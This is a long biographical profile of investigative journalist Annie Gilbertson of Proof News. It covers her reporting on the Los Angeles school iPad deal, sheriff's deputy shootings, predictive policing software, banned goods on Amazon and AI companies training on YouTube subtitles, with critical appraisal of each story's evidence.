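# Annie Gilbertson: investigative reporter and managing editor of Proof News

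## From public radio to managing editor of Proof News

Annie Gilbertson is an American investigative journalist and the managing editor of Proof News, a small nonprofit newsroom that reports on the social effects of artificial intelligence. She started her career in local public radio, covering schools and then the police, before turning to technology companies. People who follow AI mostly know her for a July 2024 story in which she and Alex Reisner, a writer and programmer, reported that major technology companies had trained AI models on subtitles from YouTube videos without the creators' knowledge.

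Training data is the text, images, audio or video an AI model learns from. Companies get much of it by scraping, which means using software to collect material from websites in bulk. Much of that material is copyrighted, and the companies usually defend the copying as fair use, the US copyright rule that permits some copying without the owner's permission.

Most of what follows about Gilbertson's career comes from short biographies that her employers and publishers posted. The biographies are broadly consistent but contain few dates. They also attribute large effects to her reporting. Type Investigations' profile *Annie Gilbertson*, for instance, credits her work with new law, law enforcement investigations and changes in corporate policy. These organizations have an interest in her reputation, so each claim needs checking against the story behind it.

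### Schools, police and podcasts

Gilbertson started out as a reporter in Alabama and Mississippi, and people still mistake her for a Southerner, according to *Annie Gilbertson*, her staff profile at The Markup. The profile doesn't include the employers or years for those first jobs.

The first firm date in Gilbertson's career is 2013, when she joined KPCC as an education reporter, by her own account in LAist's *Annie Gilbertson, Investigative Reporter*. At KPCC, the Los Angeles public radio station now called LAist, she covered the Los Angeles Unified School District and investigated a plan to equip every student with an iPad. She later covered the justice system and police shootings, and hosted *Repeat*, a KPCC podcast about a string of police shootings in South Los Angeles.

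The LAist profile is undated, but Gilbertson's appearances on WNYC, the New York public radio station, show that she had moved to law enforcement by September 2016 at the latest and was still covering it in April 2019. WNYC's *Annie Gilbertson* page includes a segment from September 1, 2016 about a new policy on officers firing at moving cars, and one from March 2017 about the conviction of Lee Baca, the former Los Angeles County sheriff. In April 2019 she returned to discuss journalists who had teamed up to read police records that a new California law had made public.

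According to her biography on Proof News' *Team* page, she spent nearly a decade in public radio. The period from 2013 to 2019 covers only six years, so at least some of her work in the South was probably in radio too. It is unclear when she left KPCC.

After KPCC, she worked for a while on podcasts for larger companies. She edited *Bad Bets*, a Wall Street Journal podcast about the collapse of the energy company Enron, and reported for Spotify podcasts on the Pandora Papers, a leak of records about offshore wealth. The Markup's profile of her described the *Bad Bets* job as recent, so she edited the podcast either before or while reporting there. The exact order of her jobs in this period is unclear.

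Gilbertson was a reporter at The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom that investigates technology companies. She wrote about banned goods for sale on Amazon and worked on an investigation of predictive policing software, which forecasts where crimes will occur so that police can patrol there. The policing investigation combined her old beat with her new one, since it examined a company's product used by police departments.

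Gilbertson lived in Los Angeles when The Markup published its profile of her. By the time Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, published its own, she had moved to Berkeley, where she teaches student journalists. That profile doesn't include the school's name or the year she started.

### Julia Angwin's newsroom

Proof News was founded by Julia Angwin, who had also started The Markup. Angwin won a Pulitzer Prize for explanatory reporting and became known for her work at The Wall Street Journal, where she brought in engineers to examine how companies track people online. She then moved to ProPublica, where she investigated racial bias in software that scores the risk posed by criminal defendants. The Markup, founded in 2018, made her way of working standard practice by publishing the method, code and data behind its investigations so that anyone could check or refute the results.

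Nieman Lab's *Proof News is Julia Angwin’s attempt to bring the scientific method* (2024) recounts that Angwin lost her post at The Markup, returned as editor-in-chief, stepped back to editor-at-large and left in 2023. At Proof she made herself both editor-in-chief and chief executive, and told Nieman Lab that she wanted more control than an editor who answers to someone else has.

Angwin announced the launch in her newsletter, *Updates from Julia*, on February 27, 2024. The Markup had almost 30 people at the time, while Proof had six: Angwin, a chief operating officer, an executive producer, two reporters and a data editor, Rina Palta. Palta's career had been similar to Gilbertson's. She had covered prisons, crime and homelessness for KPCC and for KALW in San Francisco, then worked as news editor at The Markup before leaving to join Angwin. The Markup's former managing editor Evelyn Larrubia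 and former reporter Aaron Sankin are now on Proof's advisory board.

Proof has no advertising and is free to read. Its fiscal sponsor is a registered charity called Aspiration, whose legal status lets Proof operate as a nonprofit. The supporters on Proof News' *Donors* page include the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Internet Society Foundation, the Surdna Foundation and DuckDuckGo, a search company that competes with Google, whose AI products Proof has criticized. Proof says its policy is to keep full authority over what it publishes and maintain a firewall between its coverage and all its sources of revenue.

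### The scientific method and the ingredients label

According to its founder, Proof is distinctive because it borrows from science. In *A Letter From Our Founder*, Angwin argued that the internet already has plenty of witnesses and storytellers, and that journalists are now most useful as analysts who can tell whether a striking case in a news feed is typical or a fluke. She thought the traditional ideal of objectivity was a poor guide to that job because newsrooms had turned it into a performance. Her model was Walter Lippmann, the American journalist who in 1922 urged reporters to imitate patient scientists and stop admiring whoever got the scoop.

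The reporters are meant to start with a hypothesis. They build software to collect relevant data, then analyze the data with statistics. Before publication they ask outside experts to examine the work, and afterwards they release the data for others to use.

The expert reading that Angwin calls a form of peer review is weaker than the academic kind. In academic publishing, an editor chooses the reviewers and can reject a paper on their advice. Proof's newsroom approaches the experts itself, and nothing in the letter gives them the power to stop a story. Angwin conceded much of this to Nieman Lab when its reporter, Neel Dhanesha, pointed out that Proof would have neither formal peer review nor an institutional review board, a committee that approves research on people. She replied that those processes are too slow for news and described the scientific method as "something I'm aiming toward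 but not aiming to achieve." Dhanesha also remarked that developing a hypothesis is another term for asking questions, which all reporters do.

The most concrete result is a box that Proof calls an ingredients label, after the list on a packet of food. It has five lines:

- Hypothesis: the claim that the reporters set out to test.
- Sample size: how many things they looked at, such as videos, companies or answers from a chatbot.
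- Techniques: how they gathered the material and analyzed it.
- Key findings: what the test turned up, in brief.
- Limitations: what the work could not establish, and where it might mislead.

Angwin considers the last line the most important because she thinks the news suffers from false certainty as well as falsehood. It is also the line that ordinary news stories most often lack. A reader who sees a dramatic headline can check the box to see how many cases the headline is based on and what the reporters could not verify.

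Still, Proof's own staff write the label, so it is a disclosure and not an independent check. It also suits stories built on datasets, which have an obvious sample size, better than stories built on leaked messages or court filings. For those, reporters see only what a source or a lawyer chose to hand over, and readers could learn little from a page count about what was left out. Gilbertson has done both kinds of story at Proof.

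Later that year Angwin gave a second reason for the label, which was to earn the audience's trust. She had spent 2024 on a fellowship at Harvard, studying how YouTube and TikTok creators win trust. In *The Future of Trustworthy Information*, she concluded that journalists tend to assume their audience trusts them, while online creators assume it doesn't and work to earn that trust. The label was meant to show Proof's integrity, and tools the public could use were meant to show its good will. Reisner built one such tool for the YouTube investigation, a search page where people could look up which channels were in the training data.

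Proof published that tool on July 16, 2024, and told YouTube creators the same day that AI companies had taken their words without permission. *Why News Needs an Ingredients Label*, a short note Proof posted that day, also announced the newsroom's own YouTube channel about how its reporters work.

### From reporter to managing editor

It is unclear whether Gilbertson was on the original staff of six. Nieman Lab did not name the two reporters in its account of the launch, and the bylines suggest she was not one of them. Angwin, Palta and Claire Brown were among those who wrote for Proof in February and March 2024, and the stories from April to early July in Proof News' *Archive* are by Angwin, Aaron Gordon, Janus Rose and others. Brown and Gordon both published within six weeks of the launch and could be the two unnamed reporters. Gilbertson's earliest known byline at Proof is on the YouTube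 investigation of July 16, when her title was investigative reporter. She may have worked on it for months before then, as an employee or a freelancer.

Her next story for Proof, on the chipmaker Nvidia, came out on August 9, 2024. The newsroom later paused. Its *About* page refers to "relaunching in 2026" but doesn't include a reason for the break or the date it began. Angwin was still writing about Proof as an active newsroom and asking her readers for donations in December 2024, so the pause probably began after that. A note titled "Proof News is Back" announced its return on April 28, 2026.

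The change of leadership came a little earlier. Angwin (2026) announced in *Rethinking the News*, a newsletter of February 14, that she was founding a program on independent media at Harvard's Shorenstein Center. Gilbertson was "stepping up" to become managing editor and would lead a body of work on what AI does to workers. Palta, by then Proof's managing director, was going to Harvard with Angwin as a senior data scientist. Angwin also apologized for long gaps between her newsletters, which she attributed to the strain of finishing a book and starting the Harvard program, but her apology did not cover Proof's silence.

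Angwin and Palta are both still at Proof. Angwin is now executive director, and Palta is editor-at-large and helps with data journalism and special projects. Gilbertson leads the projects and investigations, according to Proof News. Angwin called herself editor-in-chief in 2024, but nobody on the team page has that title any more, so Gilbertson seems to run the journalism day to day. She also still reports, and has a byline on a story dated September 9, 2026.

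The newsroom Gilbertson took over has a narrower subject than the one Angwin launched. In 2024, Proof News planned to cover climate change and corporate accountability as well as technology. It now defines its field as the social impacts of AI in workplaces, schools, hospitals, police departments and homes. Its working method, or at least its emphasis, has also changed. The founding letter was mostly about software and statistics. Angwin's May 2026 appeal for donations, *AI Isn’t Just Taking Jobs, It’s Transforming Them*, praised a reporter who had walked through a resort looking for hotel housekeepers willing to talk, when many workers were afraid to. Angwin wrote that Proof was investing in this "shoe-leather reporting" that year. Proof has kept the hypotheses and the label, but Gilbertson's training on local beats is of some use in reporting that depends on frightened employees.

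### Honors

Gilbertson's main award is a national Murrow Award, an American prize for broadcast and digital journalism. She and a team at The Markup won it for exposing racial bias in predictive policing software.

Gilbertson's iPad reporting at KPCC made her a finalist for an award from Investigative Reporters and Editors (IRE), a professional association. She and colleagues at the station were also finalists for an Education Writers Association award in 2015.

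People in AI know Gilbertson for the YouTube investigation, which her Proof News biography puts first. The only prize the biography mentions is the Murrow, which was for other work.

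## Investigations before Proof News: school iPads, police shootings and policing software

In June 2013, the year Gilbertson began covering the Los Angeles schools, the school board approved a contract under which Apple would supply iPads and Pearson, a large educational publisher, would supply the lessons on them. The first phase cost $30 million and covered 47 schools. The district planned to equip all of its roughly 650,000 students, at an estimated cost of $1.3 billion including Wi-Fi upgrades. Herold (2014) recounts in *Hard Lessons Learned in Ambitious L.A. iPad Initiative* that the superintendent, John Deasy, defended the rush on moral grounds, arguing that poor students should have the technology that richer students already used.

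During the rollout, students deleted the security filters, teachers complained of crashes and dead links, and Pearson had not finished the lessons. It was still unclear how the two companies had won the contract.

### The iPad emails

KPCC investigated that question through a public-records request, a legal demand for documents held by a public body, and reviewed more than 1,000 internal emails. Gilbertson's first story on them, *Doing the ‘done deal’* (2014), ran on Friday, August 22, and reported that Deasy had begun talking to Pearson and Apple nearly a year before the district asked for bids. A longer story, *LAUSD’s iPad project* (2014), followed on Monday morning.

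The correspondence with Pearson starts in April 2012, when its chief executive, Marjorie Scardino, sent what looks like her first pitch. In May, she and a sales representative, Judy Codding, had lunch with Deasy, who emailed Scardino a written plan by the end of the month. In July he met Apple and told Scardino that Apple was fully committed. The emails detailed teacher training, technical support and the price, about $160 million over five years.

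Jaime Aquino, the district's head of curriculum, had worked for a company that Pearson owned, but he warned that the schools lacked the necessary Wi-Fi, that paying teachers to attend Pearson's training would cost $2 million to $4 million, and that it might not be legal to buy lessons nobody had finished or approved. Codding saw no reason to hold competitive bidding. The district held it because it had decided to pay with construction bonds, and its rules required bids for most bond purchases over $10,000.

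Gilbertson then compared the emails with the requirements the district published on March 1, 2013. Bidders had to offer interactive English lessons for every grade and math lessons for most. They also had to include a system for tracking students' progress, on-site technical support and five years of teacher training at no extra cost, all of which Pearson had promised in 2012. Most educational software covers only a few grades, so a hardware company that wanted a different publisher would have had to combine dozens of products. The original requirements also specified a 9.7-inch touchscreen, the size of the first iPad.

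The district received 19 bids, and staff committees that did not include Deasy picked three finalists. All three used Pearson's curriculum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Top L.A. Unified officials worked with Apple/Pearson before iPad deal*.

Gilbertson's longer story gives conflicting dates for a training session that fifty teachers and administrators attended at a desert resort. The Pearson foundation paid for their rooms and meals, and Pearson gave each of them an iPad. Gilbertson dated the training to July 2013 but also put it nearly eight months before the bidding, which would make it July 2012. Her argument depends on the earlier date, because Pearson had already won the bidding by July 2013.

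Deasy canceled the contract that Monday, three days after the first story, in a letter to the school board, according to the Los Angeles Times report *Deasy canceled iPad program after records showed ties to vendors* (2014). Two days later, the district's inspector general, Ken Bramlett, said he was reopening his inquiry into the purchase. In KPCC's *Emails prompt LA schools' inspector general to reopen iPad probe* (2014), he acknowledged that his first inquiry had not included the early emails. The county district attorney had relied on that inquiry when deciding not to prosecute anyone, so readers can infer little about the emails from that decision.

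Los Angeles Times reporters had asked for the same records nearly a year earlier, but the district initially released some of them only to KPCC, according to the paper's *LAUSD officials had close ties with Apple, Pearson execs, records show*. The Times credited KPCC with publishing first. It also used the documents to trace the Apple relationship back further, to a visit that Deasy and two aides made to the company in August 2011.

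### What the emails could prove

Emails like these show who was talking to whom, when and about what, and a reporter can check them for overlap with the later bid requirements. They are much weaker evidence of motive. The requirements may have resembled Pearson's package because officials wanted Pearson to win, or because a year of conversations had persuaded them that a good product looked like this.

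Aquino's emails illustrate the difficulty. In one he told Pearson's side that the district would have to "make sure that your bid is the lowest one." The Times thought he seemed to be strategizing to get Pearson the job. In Gilbertson's account, the line appears among Aquino's objections about cost and legality, where it reads more like a warning that Pearson would have to compete. Deasy replied that he understood Aquino's points, but the Times couldn't tell which ones he meant.

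Deasy denied doing anything improper. He said the conversations had concerned only a pilot program at several schools, and he told the board there was "not even a tentative hook" for allegations of wrongdoing. There was a pilot at 13 schools, but $160 million was a large sum to discuss for it. On September 9, Gilbertson (2014) reported on the plan that Deasy had sent to Scardino in May 2012, which the district had earlier refused to release. The plan proposed competitive bidding for the district-wide expansion but required the winner to train staff on Pearson's courses. It is probably the strongest evidence she published, because it links Pearson's product to the district-wide contract in writing.

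Even so, it falls well short of a crime. Kathay Feng, a lawyer at the watchdog group California Common Cause, told Gilbertson that state law requires "free and fair" bidding but barely defines the term. The Times found no evidence in the records that Deasy or Aquino tried to influence the result after formal bidding began. Deasy had recused himself by then because he owned Apple stock.

Deasy resigned in October 2014. Federal prosecutors issued grand jury subpoenas, and in December the FBI took 20 boxes of documents from the district's headquarters. Prosecutors eventually closed the investigation without charging any current or former official, KPCC reported in *Feds won't file charges after investigation of LAUSD iPad program*. Their decision doesn't show that the bidding was proper, but they made it with far more material than Gilbertson had.

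Pearson eventually paid a $6.4 million settlement, giving the district $4.2 million and reimbursing the computer maker Lenovo for a $2.25 million credit to the district. KPCC's *LAUSD iPad settlement now coming out of Pearson’s pocket* shows that the dispute was over faulty software, which Gilbertson had also reported on, not the emails.

In her LAist profile, Gilbertson says her investigation "contributed to" the end of the program, the superintendent's resignation and the FBI investigation. That seems fair, because the rollout was already in trouble and a school board committee issued a critical 118-page report on the project in the same month. Deasy's successor, Ramon Cortines, revived the Apple deal, according to LAist's *SEC scrutinizing LAUSD's bond-funded iPad program*, and the district went from about 75,000 tablets at the time of the stories to 124,421.

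### "Repeat" and the deputies who shot more than once

Gilbertson's police reporting began with a KPCC data project that she led with Frank Stoltze. The project counted at least 375 civilians shot by on-duty officers in Los Angeles County over five years, and KQED featured it in *'Officer Involved' Project Examines 5 Years of Police Shootings in L.A*. In February 2018, KPCC released "Repeat," a podcast about how the county sheriff's department investigates its own deputies after such shootings.

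The reporting team found in county records that more than 30 deputies had opened fire at least three times in their careers. Together they had used deadly force at least 136 times, according to the Online News Association's page on the podcast *Repeat*. One deputy, Gonzalo Inzunza, had shot at four people in seven months. Officials ruled all four shootings justified, but three of the men he shot at gave Gilbertson a different account.

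She spent most time on Tennell Billups, whom Inzunza shot and wounded during a burglary in April 2011. Inzunza told investigators that Billups had pointed a gun at him. Billups said he had no gun and that the deputy had planted one. Gilbertson went through hundreds of pages of files from the sheriff, the district attorney and the court, and LAist's *LA Sheriff Probes Claim Of False Statements, Excessive Force In Deputy Shooting* lists the problems that came out of them:

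- Inzunza's partner did not see a gun in Billups's hand, though he did see Inzunza pick one up.
- Inzunza put the gun in his own pocket.
- Tests found no DNA linking it to Billups.
- The gun could not fire.

Billups is a poor witness, however. He admitted that he had lied to investigators in the hospital about why he was there. He pleaded guilty to the burglary and other crimes, and said yes when the judge asked whether he had used a firearm. But he took a deal while facing a possible life sentence, so the plea is not conclusive either. A missing DNA match can't show that a deputy planted a gun. Gilbertson had good reason to think that the original investigation had left obvious questions unanswered, and the podcast was more about that than about Billups's innocence.

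Two official reviews followed. Inspector General Max Huntsman, the department's watchdog, ordered a review of how the department investigates shootings in general and of deputies involved in several shootings. Then, in a letter to Billups dated May 23, Sheriff Jim McDonnell said his department was reviewing the claims of false statements and excessive force. It is unclear what either review concluded. Supporters of a state bill to open up police conduct records also cited the podcast.

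### Predictive policing

At The Markup, Gilbertson worked on the same subject with a much larger dataset. PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, based its forecasts only on the type, location, date and time of past crime reports. It gave police maps marked with boxes 500 feet on each side and advised officers to spend their free time inside the boxes. PredPol did not use race as an input and said this removed the risk of civil rights violations.

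*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* tested that claim. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo published it together in December 2021. The Markup's byline listed Aaron Sankin, Dhruv Mehrotra of Gizmodo, Surya Mattu and Gilbertson. Gizmodo's also included Dell Cameron, Daniel Lempres and Josh Lash.

Mehrotra found the data using a search engine he had built for police records. His first search, for "PredPol," turned up Los Angeles police files in a cloud storage folder with no password. By altering the web addresses, he reached nearly eight million prediction reports from dozens of other places. Angwin, then The Markup's editor-in-chief, gave this account in its *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021). She wrote that Mehrotra and Mattu analyzed the data and that Sankin interviewed a police official, but she did not describe Gilbertson's part.

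The Markup (2021) published its full method with the story. The team started with 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They kept only US city and county agencies with at least six months of data and threw out predictions from outside the contract dates, which left 5.9 million predictions for 38 agencies. They matched each prediction to its census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and ranked the block groups in each jurisdiction by number of predictions. Then they compared the residents of the top, middle and bottom 5 percent of block groups with the jurisdiction as a whole.

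| Group | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where its share was above average in the least-targeted areas | Median correlation with number of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 of 38 | 6 of 38 | 0.16 |
| Latino | 21 of 38 | 7 of 38 | 0.14 |
| White | 8 of 38 | 28 of 38 | −0.26 |

The main finding was that in 32 of the 38 places, or 84 percent, the most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents. The share of places is lower for either group alone, and barely more than half for Latinos. Low-income households were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas in 27 places. The correlations are weak, as the team acknowledged. Ten jurisdictions did not follow the pattern, in some cases because the software flagged shopping-center parking lots in well-off neighborhoods.

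A block group is much bigger than a prediction box, so the team also looked at single blocks in 135 areas where the population had changed little since the 2010 census. In 89 of them, the most-targeted blocks had even more Black or Latino residents than the surrounding area. This suggests the main analysis understated the disparity, though those areas were only 2 percent of the total.

PredPol's chief executive, Brian MacDonald, complained that the analysis used reports "found on the internet" and called the data erroneous and incomplete. He conceded that the reports appeared to be PredPol's own. Most of the errors he named were predictions made after contracts had ended, which the team had already removed. He also said the software sent police where people reported more crime. The company's founders had calculated in 2018 that in Indianapolis the software would have exposed Latino residents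 to two to four times as much patrolling as White residents. MacDonald said PredPol did not change the algorithm because doing so would reduce protection for the neighborhoods with the most victims.

MacDonald's argument deserves a better answer than it got. If poor neighborhoods have more burglaries, an accurate forecast will predict more burglaries there, so an unequal map doesn't prove that the forecast is biased. The journalist Jesse Singal dismissed the article as "extremely silly and misleading" in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* (2022). The reporters replied to MacDonald that crime reports are skewed because White and wealthier victims of violence are less likely to call the police. But the gap they cited between income groups was 12 percent, while the software made 2,900 predictions at one housing complex in Elgin, Illinois, and 154 in a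 mostly White area four miles away. Underreporting can't explain much of that difference. More crime could explain it, and so could a heavy police presence that generated its own reports, which also went into the software, but the data can't separate these two explanations.

The team also could not show that the predictions changed what police did. They filed more than 100 public-records requests, and most agencies refused. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the boxes were the same whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. The word "perpetuates" in the headline therefore goes further than what the investigation established, which was that predictions fell unevenly by race and income. Nobody outside the company had been able to check that on real predictions before.

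The 2021 story also did not test the software's accuracy, because a patrol that scares off a burglar makes a correct prediction look wrong. The Markup's *Predictive policing software terrible at predicting crimes* (2023) examined 23,631 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 percent matched a reported crime. Deterrence is a weak explanation for that result, since Plainfield's possibly incomplete logs show officers responding to under 2 percent of predictions. If that accuracy is typical, MacDonald's defense is much weaker.

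### Banned goods on Amazon

The Amazon investigation of June 2020 was a simpler test. Amazon publishes long lists of products it bans from its US site. Gilbertson and another Markup journalist picked five categories related to weapons, drugs, theft, spying and dangerous materials, and listed 279 banned items specific enough to search for. They spent three weeks in February and April searching for each one by name, synonym and slang. Both journalists verified every listing, and two weapons experts checked the gun parts.

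The reporters searched Amazon for 279 banned items and found 57 of them, in 97 listings, according to The Markup's *How We Investigated Banned Items on Amazon.com* (2020). Weapons and related items made up 36 of the listings, and drugs and drug equipment made up 31. Amazon itself was the seller in five cases. These figures don't measure how common banned goods are on the site, because the reporters recorded only a few listings when they found many of the same kind. The method and the main story also differ slightly, for example on whether at least eight or at least four listings carried the "Amazon's Choice" label.

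The reporters also tried to list an AR-15 wrench and a ten-round magazine for sale, but Amazon blocked both when they were described accurately. After the reporters removed "AR-15" from the text and put the items in the wrong category, Amazon accepted the wrench. The magazine also needed a newly bought product code. The reporters took both listings down before anyone could buy the items. This test is more persuasive than the count because it shows how a seller with no history could get past the filters.

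The main story, The Markup's *Amazon's Enforcement Failures Leave Open a Back Door* (2020), opens with a man who made counterfeit opioids on pill presses from Amazon. Two people died after taking his pills. Amazon said its rules still allowed the presses in 2016, when he was making the pills, so the deaths are stronger evidence that the ban matters than that Amazon failed to enforce it.

Amazon removed most of the listings and six search suggestions, including one for making Xanax pills. It also changed its policy on peptides, short chains of amino acids that some athletes inject to build muscle or heal injuries. Sellers labeled them as research chemicals. Amazon maintained that it did not sell injectable drugs, but in May 2020 it told The Markup that it would restrict peptides. In August and September, reporters found 66 more peptide listings, and customer reviews on at least 18 showed that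 people were taking the drugs. Amazon then said it had decided to stop allowing the products and removed all 66, as The Markup reported in *Labeled “Research” Chemicals, Doping Drugs Sold Openly on Amazon.com* (2020). In December 2025 the Associated Press found peptides for sale on Amazon again, according to Newser's *Sports Doping by Mail* (2025).

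## The investigation of YouTube subtitles used to train AI

The YouTube investigation started from a dataset that anyone could download. On July 16, 2024, Proof News and Wired jointly published Gilbertson and Reisner's story, *Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic Used Thousands of Swiped YouTube Videos to Train AI*. Gilbertson and Reisner reported that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic, Salesforce and others had trained AI models on subtitles from 173,536 YouTube videos.

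The headline is slightly inaccurate, because the companies used a dataset of the videos' subtitles, without images or sound. The dataset was public, so the reporters didn't need a leak or a records request. They had to work out whose words were in it, and then which companies had trained on it.

### How EleutherAI made the dataset

The subtitles are part of the Pile, a text collection of about 800 gigabytes that the nonprofit EleutherAI released in 2020 for training language models. EleutherAI wanted people outside the big technology companies to be able to build models too. The Pile combines 22 sources, including English Wikipedia, US patents, proceedings of the European Parliament and emails from Enron employees. YouTube Subtitles is the fourth-smallest.

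Sid Black, a founder of EleutherAI, made the subtitle set with a script. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021), in *The Pile*, described the process in three steps:

1. They wrote some search terms by hand, asked OpenAI's GPT-3 model for more, threw out the bad suggestions and repeated this until the list was long enough.
2. They collected 1,000 YouTube videos for each term and removed duplicates.
3. They downloaded the subtitles for each video in every available language, but only subtitles that a person had written. They left out the ones YouTube generates automatically.

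The final list had 495 search terms, according to documentation the reporters found on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Many were educational, such as "quantum chromodynamics," but the list also included "funny vloggers," "cake recipe," "infowars" and "flat earth," which helps explain why the dataset contains conspiracy videos. At 1,000 videos per term, the searches could have returned at most 495,000 videos. About a third as many ended up in the dataset, presumably because many results were duplicates or had no human-written subtitles.

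YouTube's terms of service prohibit people from accessing videos by "automated means," and EleutherAI knew it had not complied. Gao and colleagues published a table showing, for each source, whether they had followed the host's terms and whether the authors had consented. YouTube Subtitles and four other sources failed on both counts. The team said the other four were already circulating, while it had made the YouTube set itself. It argued that using all five did little extra harm because they were widely available and individual files in the Pile were hard to identify. This defense is weak for YouTube Subtitles, which nobody had published before.

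EleutherAI did not respond to Proof's questions about permission. It had already acknowledged in a table that it did not have permission, but Proof's story doesn't mention the table.

YouTube also could have done more to prevent the scraping. Black's script relied on code by Jonas Depoix, a machine learning engineer, that requests subtitles the way a viewer's browser does. Depoix had written on GitHub that YouTube had many ways to block the code and had not used them. A Google spokesperson told Proof that the company had taken action against unauthorized scraping over the years but did not answer questions about other companies training on the material.

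### Matching the words to their owners

A YouTuber who downloaded the Pile would have struggled to find anything in it. EleutherAI had kept only the text and shuffled the documents from all 22 sources together, according to *Datasheet for the Pile* (Biderman, Bicheno and Gao, 2022). Gilbertson and Reisner linked the subtitles to YouTube videos and the videos to channels, work that their ingredients label covers in a single line. They probably also recovered the videos' identifiers, because text alone can't show that a video has since disappeared from YouTube.

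Gao and colleagues at EleutherAI had gathered subtitles for 173,651 videos, only 115 more than Proof found, which is a good sign that the matching worked.

The dataset contains 489 million words, or about 2,800 per video, which is roughly 20 minutes of talk at an ordinary speaking pace. The average video has less talk than that because the word count includes translations of many videos into languages such as Japanese, German and Arabic.

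The videos came from more than 48,000 channels, an average of fewer than four each, but some channels supplied hundreds. The educational series Crash Course had 871 videos in the set, the gamers Jacksepticeye and PewDiePie had 377 and 337, and a talking parrot called Einstein had 146. The set also included videos from Khan Academy, MIT, Harvard, the BBC and NPR. MrBeast, who had 289 million subscribers, had only two videos in it, and the tech reviewer Marques Brownlee had seven. The story spread because of the famous names, but they give a poor idea of where most of the text came from.

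More than 12,000 of the videos, about 7 percent, were no longer on YouTube. At least one creator had deleted their entire online presence. Deleting a video does not remove copies that other people have already downloaded, and the Pile remained on file-sharing services after it disappeared from its official download site.

The subtitles make up less than 1 percent of the Pile. Proof gave their size as 5.7 gigabytes, about 0.7 percent of the collection. Gao and colleagues gave a smaller figure, equal to about 4 gigabytes, or less than half a percent. It is unclear why the two figures differ.

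### Connecting the data to companies

Companies rarely disclose their training data, so the reporters searched research papers and online posts for any mention of the Pile or YouTube Subtitles. They then asked each company for comment.

| Company | Link to the Pile | Reply to Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Confirmed using it for Claude, its AI assistant | Denied wrongdoing |
| Salesforce | Its own research paper, and the company's confirmation | The data was public and the work was research |
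| Apple | Documents about its OpenELM model | None before publication |
| Nvidia | Its own papers and posts | Declined to comment |
| Bloomberg | Its own publications | None |
| Databricks | Its own publications | None |

This is good evidence that all six used the Pile, because companies have little reason to invent such a claim in their own papers. It is weaker evidence that they used the subtitles, because anyone training a model on the Pile can leave parts of it out. Biderman and colleagues listed several models whose developers had used only selected parts, but knew of no comparable use of YouTube Subtitles.

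In an interview for Marketplace's *For data-hungry tech companies, YouTube is a gold mine* (2024), Gilbertson said the companies had used either the Pile or its YouTube part, which is a more careful claim than the one in the investigation's headline.

Bloomberg's training data included the YouTube subtitles. *BloombergGPT* (2023), the company's paper on its language model for finance, put the Pile at about 26 percent of the training data. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) reproduces Bloomberg's full breakdown, which lists YouTube Subtitles at 0.19 percent. The evidence that Anthropic trained on the subtitles is also fairly strong. Its spokesperson, Jennifer Martinez, described them as "a very small subset" of the Pile and did not say that Anthropic had removed them, which she would have had reason to mention.

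### The replies, and how good they are

Martinez argued mainly that YouTube's terms cover "direct use of its platform," which is different from using the Pile. She referred questions about possible violations to the Pile's authors. Brownlee, whose own videos were in the set, made a similar point in a post quoted in Tubefilter's *Creators need stronger protections to combat an “evolving problem”* (2024), writing that "Apple technically avoids 'fault' here because they're not the ones scraping." He added that the problem would last a long time.

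This argument seems right about YouTube's terms, since a company could get the Pile from EleutherAI without ever visiting YouTube. But it doesn't address copyright, which creators keep when they upload an original video, as Nieman Lab (2025) noted. Getting the subtitles second-hand still involves copying them, and whether fair use permits that is a separate question. The argument also doesn't help a company that scrapes YouTube itself. Three YouTube channels have since accused Apple of doing so in a lawsuit, according to OECD's *Apple Sued for Using YouTube Videos to Train AI Models Without Permission* (2026).

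Salesforce's vice president of AI research, Caiming Xiong, stressed that the dataset was "publicly available" and that the company had built its model for academic and research purposes. The dataset was publicly available, but that doesn't mean the creators had agreed to its use. On the claim about research, Proof pointed out that Salesforce released the model to the public in 2022 and that people had downloaded it at least 86,000 times. Proof did not name the model, but it was probably CodeGen, which writes computer code. *CodeGen* (2022) records that Salesforce released it openly, and *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that its developers trained it first on the Pile.

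On July 18, two days after the story, Apple told 9to5Mac that OpenELM did not power any of its AI features, including Apple Intelligence, the set of tools it was about to add to iPhones and Macs. Apple said it had made the model to contribute to research. It also said it had no plans for new versions, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence wasn't trained on stolen YouTube videos*.

This is consistent with Gilbertson and Reisner's report that Apple had trained OpenELM on the Pile. But they had also described OpenELM as "high-profile" and noted that it came out weeks before Apple announced AI features for its devices. A reader could easily have concluded that the subtitles had been used to train those features, and Apple was entitled to correct that. The subtitles were also a very small part of OpenELM's training data. The paper *OpenELM* (Mehta, Sekhavat and colleagues, 2024) gives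 the training data for one version as 1.5 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. If Apple used the whole subtitle set once, the subtitles made up about a thousandth of that.

The hypothesis has a bigger weakness. According to the ingredients label, Proof set out to test whether AI companies were using YouTube videos to build models "that may come to compete against YouTube creators." The evidence supports the claim that companies used the videos, but the claim about competition is a prediction, and some of the models in the story don't fit it well. For example, models for writing code or reading financial news are unlikely to take viewers from Crash Course.

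David Pakman, who hosts a politics show, gave the closest thing to an example of harm from the training. He had found a TikTok video in which a cloned voice of Tucker Carlson, the conservative commentator, read one of Pakman's scripts word for word. That is alarming, but whoever made it could have copied the script straight from Pakman's video, so it doesn't show that training on the subtitles did any harm.

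### What was new

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the story was "nothing new" because the Pile was four years old and developers had been training models on it since before most people had heard of language models. Abigail Thorn, who makes the philosophy channel Philosophy Tube, had claimed that EleutherAI sold the data to Apple and Nvidia, and Willison pointed out that it had given the Pile away for free. He found the reaction to the story notable because he doubted anyone would have cared four years earlier.

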